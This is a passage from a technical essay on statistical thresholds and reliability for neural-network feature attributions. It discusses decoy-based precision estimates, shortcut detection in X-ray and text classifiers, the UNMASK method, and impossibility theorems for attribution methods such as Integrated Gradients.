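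To measure recall, they added 400 artificial variants, generated from people's heights so that they would correlate with height. A person can have zero, one or two copies of a variant. For 100 of the variants, each copy has the same effect (additive). For another 100, a single copy has the full effect (dominant), and for another 100, only two copies together have an effect (recessive). The last 100 form 50 pairs that affect height almost only in combination. The table shows how many of the artificial variants scored in the top 1% of all variants, where a random ranking would place 1% of them.

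| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear test of each variant separately | 100% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient | 100% | 99% | 15% | 20% |
| Integrated Gradients | 100% | 39% | 1% | 20% |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 100% | 99% | 24% | 21% |

The additive variants were an easy test because, with about 240,000 people in the training data, even the weakest target correlation with height (0.018) was nearly nine times the standard error. Pairs were much harder even with this much data, and the network's scores missed four out of five of them.

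The reference input may explain why Integrated Gradients missed so many dominant variants. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype as the reference, and only 10% to 14% of people carried a given dominant variant. Everyone else had the reference value and so scored zero, which lowers the global average. SmoothGrad averages the scores over several copies of the input with random noise added. The noise moves everyone away from the reference, and recall rose to 99%.

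To estimate precision, they gave every real variant a decoy and trained a new network on both. To make the decoys, they loaded the genotypes in chunks and shuffled the people within each chunk. Each decoy keeps its variant's frequency, and decoys from the same chunk keep their correlations with each other. But the shuffle breaks the decoys' links with height and with the real variants, so they are closer to shadow features than to knockoffs.

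If irrelevant variants and decoys are exchangeable, the number of decoys above a cut-off estimates the number of irrelevant real variants above it, much as in the knockoff method:

$$\text{estimated precision} = 1 - \frac{\text{decoys above the cut-off}}{\text{real variants above the cut-off}}.$$

| Share of all inputs selected | Precision, gradient | Precision, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
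| Top 1% | 92% | 77% |
| Top 5% | 65% | 50% |
| Top 10% | 51% | 37% |
| Top 20% | 36% | 24% |

The same conventional cut-off therefore gives very different error rates for different methods. The top 1% contained 11,703 inputs. For the gradient, about 900 of these were decoys and 10,800 were real, which would meet a target error rate of 10%. For Integrated Gradients, about 2,200 were decoys, so a user with the same target would need a stricter cut-off.

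A stricter threshold also misses more relevant variants. Subtracting the number of decoys from the number of real variants gives an estimate of about 9,900 relevant variants in the gradient's top 1% and about 50,600 in its top 20%. The top 1% has a much smaller share of irrelevant variants, but it leaves out about four-fifths of the relevant variants that the top 20% seems to contain.

These precision figures are estimates, not comparisons with planted truth. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so many irrelevant variants are correlated with a relevant neighbour, while their decoys are not. Such a variant can outscore the decoys, just as a noisy copy outscores its shadow, and the formula counts it as a success. The true precision could therefore be much lower if success requires a variant to add information beyond its neighbours. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge that their decoys don't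 reproduce the full correlations, and suggest knockoffs as an alternative that requires more computation.

### The same variant in another training run

The recall and precision figures each come from a single trained network. To see how much scores vary, Reynolds and Pan trained ten more networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. A typical variant's score had a standard deviation across these networks of 38% to 46% of its average.

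That is a lot of variation for a feature near a threshold. Suppose a variant's average score is 20% above the threshold and its standard deviation is 40% of the average. If the scores are normally distributed, the variant falls below the threshold in about a third of the runs. Averaging over ten networks would reduce the standard deviation to about 13% of the average, and the variant would fall below the threshold about one time in ten. The null scores would also have to be averaged over ten networks, since averaging shrinks the variation in noise scores too.

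The typical variation was somewhat larger in deeper networks, at 29% to 34% with two hidden layers and 36% to 44% with four. These figures are for variation between networks trained on the same people. A new sample of people would add more, particularly in a study as small as the hospital's.

### Comparing one threshold with another

None of these benchmarks compares thresholds from shuffled features, knockoffs and permuted labels on the same neural network. Passemiers and colleagues included DeepPINK but used only its feature ranking, and Reynolds and Pan used only shuffled decoys. DeepPINK's simulations tested only the knockoff threshold, and PowerShap's simulations used a tree-based model.

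A fair comparison would need planted copies as well as independent noise, because only useless copies like the one in the ridge example would show the advantage of knockoffs over the other two. It should also include patterns like XOR and report how well the network predicts, so that readers can tell whether the threshold is too strict or the network learned nothing.

Measuring a method's false discovery rate on data with known answers would take many repetitions. Suppose the method selects ten features each time and each has an independent 10% chance of being irrelevant. The share of false discoveries then has a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points between repetitions. After 20 repetitions, the average still has a standard error of about two points, so a true rate of 13% could pass for 10%. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 360 repetitions. If each repetition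 trains one network on the original labels and 99 on shuffled labels, that would mean training 36,000 networks.

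## What a threshold cannot show

Suppose the hospital also trains a network to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. Most of its arthritis cases come from one clinic, whose machine prints the clinic's initials in a corner of every image. The network learns to use the initials, and an attribution method gives them a high score. The score is correct because erasing the initials would change the prediction.

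The initials would also outscore shadow features and the null scores from permuted labels, because they are linked to arthritis in the hospital's data. They could outscore a knockoff too, since they identify the clinic, which may help the network when the rest of the image is ambiguous. Relying on them becomes a problem only when another hospital uses the network.

A good threshold removes most spurious attributions, which are scores that suggest relevance where there is none. It doesn't reliably remove shortcuts, which are features that the network really uses although their link to the target is accidental. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because it discards weak but genuine findings before it discards a high-scoring shortcut such as the initials on a knee X-ray. Deciding whether the network should use a feature requires knowledge of knees and X-ray machines.

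### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

The hospital might still notice the shortcut if the initials light up on an attribution map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works when the user doesn't know what to look for. (Adebayo was also the first author of the weight-randomisation checks of 2018.)

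They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For some networks, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They then added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the signal. They called a network a shortcut model if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three signals.

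To measure false alarms, they showed tagged images to both kinds of network. They then compared the attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images. In each cell below, the first number is for networks that use the tag and the second is for normal networks.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 and 0.56 | 0.51 and 0.42 | 0.71 and 0.76 |
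| SmoothGrad | 0.66 and 0.53 | 0.49 and 0.48 | 0.76 and 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 and 0.46 | 0.47 and 0.41 | 0.79 and 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 and 0.61 | 0.76 and 0.63 | 0.88 and 0.81 |

Maps from normal networks and maps from networks that used the tag are often about equally similar to the ideal map. For dogs, the gradient maps of normal networks looked more like the ideal map than those of networks that used the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution methods can indicate a shortcut that the network does not use.

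Some of these false alarms may be less serious than they look. The ideal map is mostly blank, so a map can resemble it without highlighting the tag much. A normal network may also use the tag a little, because the 10% limit counts only images whose predicted class changes. If the tag raised the probability of a class from 0.1 to 0.4 without making that class the top prediction, a score above zero for the tag would be correct.

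The similarity index also needs a null value. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, computed the false-alarm measure for maps of pure noise and got 0.996, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity close to zero for random images. Scaling could explain the difference, because the index contains constants that push it towards 1 when the values in a map are small compared with the range it assumes. A similarity of 0.56 is therefore hard to interpret without the same index computed for maps that carry no information.

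The harder case is a user who has only images without the tag. For this case, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of shortcut models with those of normal networks, reasoning that similar maps would not alert anyone. For every method except Guided Backpropagation, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is fairly low by their own rule of thumb. But two normal networks with different starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps, and the study did not measure how similar those maps would be.

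For each signal, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it, and tested the classifier on maps from 60 networks it had not seen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the classifier was right 51% of the time on maps of pure noise. With maps from Integrated Gradients, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one data set and at least 98% on the other. On the second data set, it was almost as accurate for images that didn't contain the signal and belonged to unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing unusual.

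So the maps can contain traces of a shortcut that people can't see. But the classifier learned from 140 networks labeled by whether they used that shortcut, and a user who could supply those labels would already know about it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For shortcut models, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious, but most did not reject the model. The only median below 3 came from warned participants who used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names, so they had to know which concept to test.

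### From a suspicion to an intervention

Once someone can name a possible shortcut, they can remove it from the input and see whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both steps for networks that classify text. Its main example is a task in which the network decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

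A language model proposes patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation", and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false. The program tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, controls the false discovery rate with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and repeats the test on separate examples. It started with 625 candidates and kept ten.

To test whether a network uses a pattern found in the data, one language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and another checks the rewrites. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label. A pattern counts as used if the rewriting lowers the predicted probability of the label associated with it by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

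BERT used nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, used six. The table shows four of them. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

| Pattern | Odds ratio | Average drop, in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | 3.5 | 15.0 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.9 | 7.9 | yes | yes |
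| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | 3.4 | 6.7 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | 10.0 | 7.4 | no | no |

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a network may not use even a strong association in the data. That is true in general, but this row is a weak example. The reported drop of 7.4 points is larger than the 6.7 points in the row above, so the pattern probably failed the significance test. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which may have left too few examples for a clear result.

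They also tested 13 patterns in film reviews, mostly words of praise or criticism such as "stupid", and found that BERT used none of them. An attribution method could still be correct to give "stupid" a high score in the original review. The rewritten review has to stay negative, so BERT can reach the same prediction from the words that remain or replace "stupid".

In networks that detect toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. Removing mentions of race or ethnicity lowered it by 46 points. *UNMASK* lists both patterns as spurious, although insults, unlike mentions of someone's ethnicity, are part of what makes a comment toxic. The intervention shows that the network responds to both, but a person still has to decide which response is a mistake.

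The method can find only patterns that can be written in a line of code, which excludes most shortcuts that involve topic or style. A rewrite can also change more than the intended pattern. When several patterns occur in one text, the program usually removes them together, so the measured drop can overstate the effect of each.

### An attribution score as a hypothesis test

Rewriting text takes effort, so people often try to infer the effect of a change from attribution scores instead. A doctor might see a high score for a blood value and conclude that a small change in it would change the patient's predicted risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, such conclusions can be no more reliable than guessing.

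They treat the doctor's conclusion as a hypothesis test about an already trained model $f$. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays the same when feature $j$ changes by up to $\delta$ around the patient's value, and the alternative that it changes by at least $\varepsilon$. A test is any rule $h$ that takes the attribution scores $a(f)$ and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. With $F_0$ for the models that satisfy the null hypothesis and $F_1$ for those that satisfy the alternative, the rule's performance is

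$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in F_0}\big[1 - h(a(f))\big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(a(f)).$$

Specificity is thus the guaranteed chance of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of correctly rejecting it. Both describe the worst case over all models in their class. A coin toss has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, and a rule that always rejects has 0 and 1. Any rule that ignores the scores gets a sum of exactly 1. The theorem states that rules that use the scores can't do better:

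$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

The result applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and the interventional Shapley value. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The class of models must also include functions made of a few straight pieces, as most classes of neural networks do. Some reference values must lie outside the range around the patient that the question is about.

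A single feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. By completeness, the score must then equal the output at the patient's value minus the output at the reference. Suppose the reference is 0, the patient's value is 2, and the doctor wants to know what happens between 1.5 and 2.5.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
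| $\max(x/3,\; x - 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(x,\; 3 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each model's slope is constant between 1.5 and 2.5. All three models get a score of 1, but a small increase in the feature leaves the first model's output unchanged, raises the second's and lowers the third's. Suppose a rule rejects the hypothesis "the output stays the same" with probability $t$ when the score is 1. It then rejects with probability $t$ for both the first model, where the hypothesis is true, and the second, where it is false. Its specificity is therefore at most $1 - t$ and its sensitivity at most $t$, so they add up to at most 1.

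The same construction works for any two kinds of local behaviour and any score. We keep the piece of the function around the patient and attach a straight line from it to whatever output at the reference gives the desired score. For a model with many features, we add up such functions, and each feature keeps its score by linearity.

The plain gradient would tell the three models apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient is always right about sufficiently small changes to the input. The test can fail for larger changes. Complete methods can fail even for small changes, because their scores also depend on the model's behavior at the distant reference.

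### Are such models common?

A worst case may not matter if training rarely produces it, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages, first for a very simple class of models. Let $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and take an input of 1. If the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score is $0.4a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. The two have opposite signs when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so someone who used the sign of the score to decide whether to raise or lower the feature would be wrong about 30% of the time.

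They then trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images. One task was to decide whether a feature matters near a given example. They varied the feature by up to 10% of its range and counted it as important if the output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. The test declared a feature important if its absolute score exceeded a threshold, and they tried 40 thresholds.

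For Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, the trade-off between false positives and detections was close to that of guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

The experiments cover a wide range of thresholds, so a better choice of threshold would not have made these scores much better. A null baseline that set one threshold for all features would only have picked a point on a curve that is close to guessing. Separate thresholds for each feature, like those of PIMP, could in principle do better, but the experiments didn't test them.

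### What the theorems leave to null baselines

The theorem allows a test to have a low false positive rate. A rule that ignores the scores and rejects at random 5% of the time has a specificity of 95%. The theorem implies that any rule with this specificity has a guaranteed sensitivity of at most 5%, so no rule can have both a low false positive rate and a high sensitivity for every model in the class.

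Null baselines don't provide that guarantee. When the hospital compares a measurement with 19 dummies, the 5% false positive rate applies to measurements that are irrelevant in the same sense as the dummies. The rate is an average over random dummies, patients and training runs, and it holds only if the measurement is exchangeable with the dummies. Bilodeau and colleagues instead study how one fixed, trained model behaves near one patient.

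Knockoffs bound the false discovery rate even when the score carries no information about the model's local behaviour, so the theorem is compatible with that bound.

Users make mistakes when they treat a result about one null hypothesis as a result about another. Suppose the hospital's network has learned $\min(x, 1)$ for a blood value, and the dummies score about 0.1. A patient with a value of 2 gets a score of 1, far above every dummy's score. The network uses the blood value, which may well be linked to readmission. But lowering it from 2 to 1.5 would not change this patient's predicted risk.

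Comparing a feature's score with the scores of dummy features in the same network doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem allows the rule $h$ to use the scores of all features. If we added the same dummy features, with the same small weights, to each of the three models in the table, every comparison would come out the same, even though the blood value has a different local effect in each model.

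A result can also be useful when the theorem's worst case makes it look worthless. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the model never uses the feature, and the rule might be "reject if the score isn't zero". If the scores are exact, this rule has a specificity of 1 by the dummy axiom, so a non-zero score proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. But effects can cancel, so the rule's guaranteed sensitivity is 0, and sensitivity and specificity again sum to 1.

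### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether the output rises by at least $\varepsilon$ when one feature increases by up to $\delta$, the user runs the model on $n$ random values from that range and checks whether any of them produces such a rise. If no value in the range does, no sample can show one, so the test has no false positives.

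The chance of a detection depends on how abruptly the model can change. If the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature, a rise of $\varepsilon$ can't be an isolated spike. The output has to be raised over a stretch of width $2\varepsilon/L$, and each random value hits that stretch with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. After $n$ tries, the sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

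With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, and five tries give a sensitivity of 92%. If $p$ features can change together, as with the pixels of a watermark, a try must land in the right stretch for all of them at once, which happens with probability $0.4^p$. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity of 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs of the model.

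This figure is too low for the worst case. The formula assumes that the peak of the rise lies well inside the range. If the peak lies at the edge, half the stretch falls outside, and the probability of a hit is only $0.2^p$. The table shows the number of runs needed for 90% sensitivity in that case.

| Features that change together | Peak well inside the range | Peak at the edge for every feature |
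|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 22 million |
| 20 | 210 million | 220 trillion |

The number of runs grows exponentially either way, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no better choice of inputs avoids this for every model in the class. A steeper model also needs more runs, and users rarely know $L$ for a trained network. If the same values of $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $L$ applied, the hospital could test its 200 measurements one at a time with 11 runs each, or 2,200 runs per patient. These tests would take little computation, but they would miss effects that appear only when two measurements change together.

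Testing whether the arthritis network relies on the clinic's initials takes far less computation than trying every combination of pixel values. The hospital can paste the initials onto X-rays from other clinics, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their tag, and compare the network's predictions with and without them. For 200 X-rays this takes 400 runs of the network and no attribution scores, but someone has to suspect the initials first.
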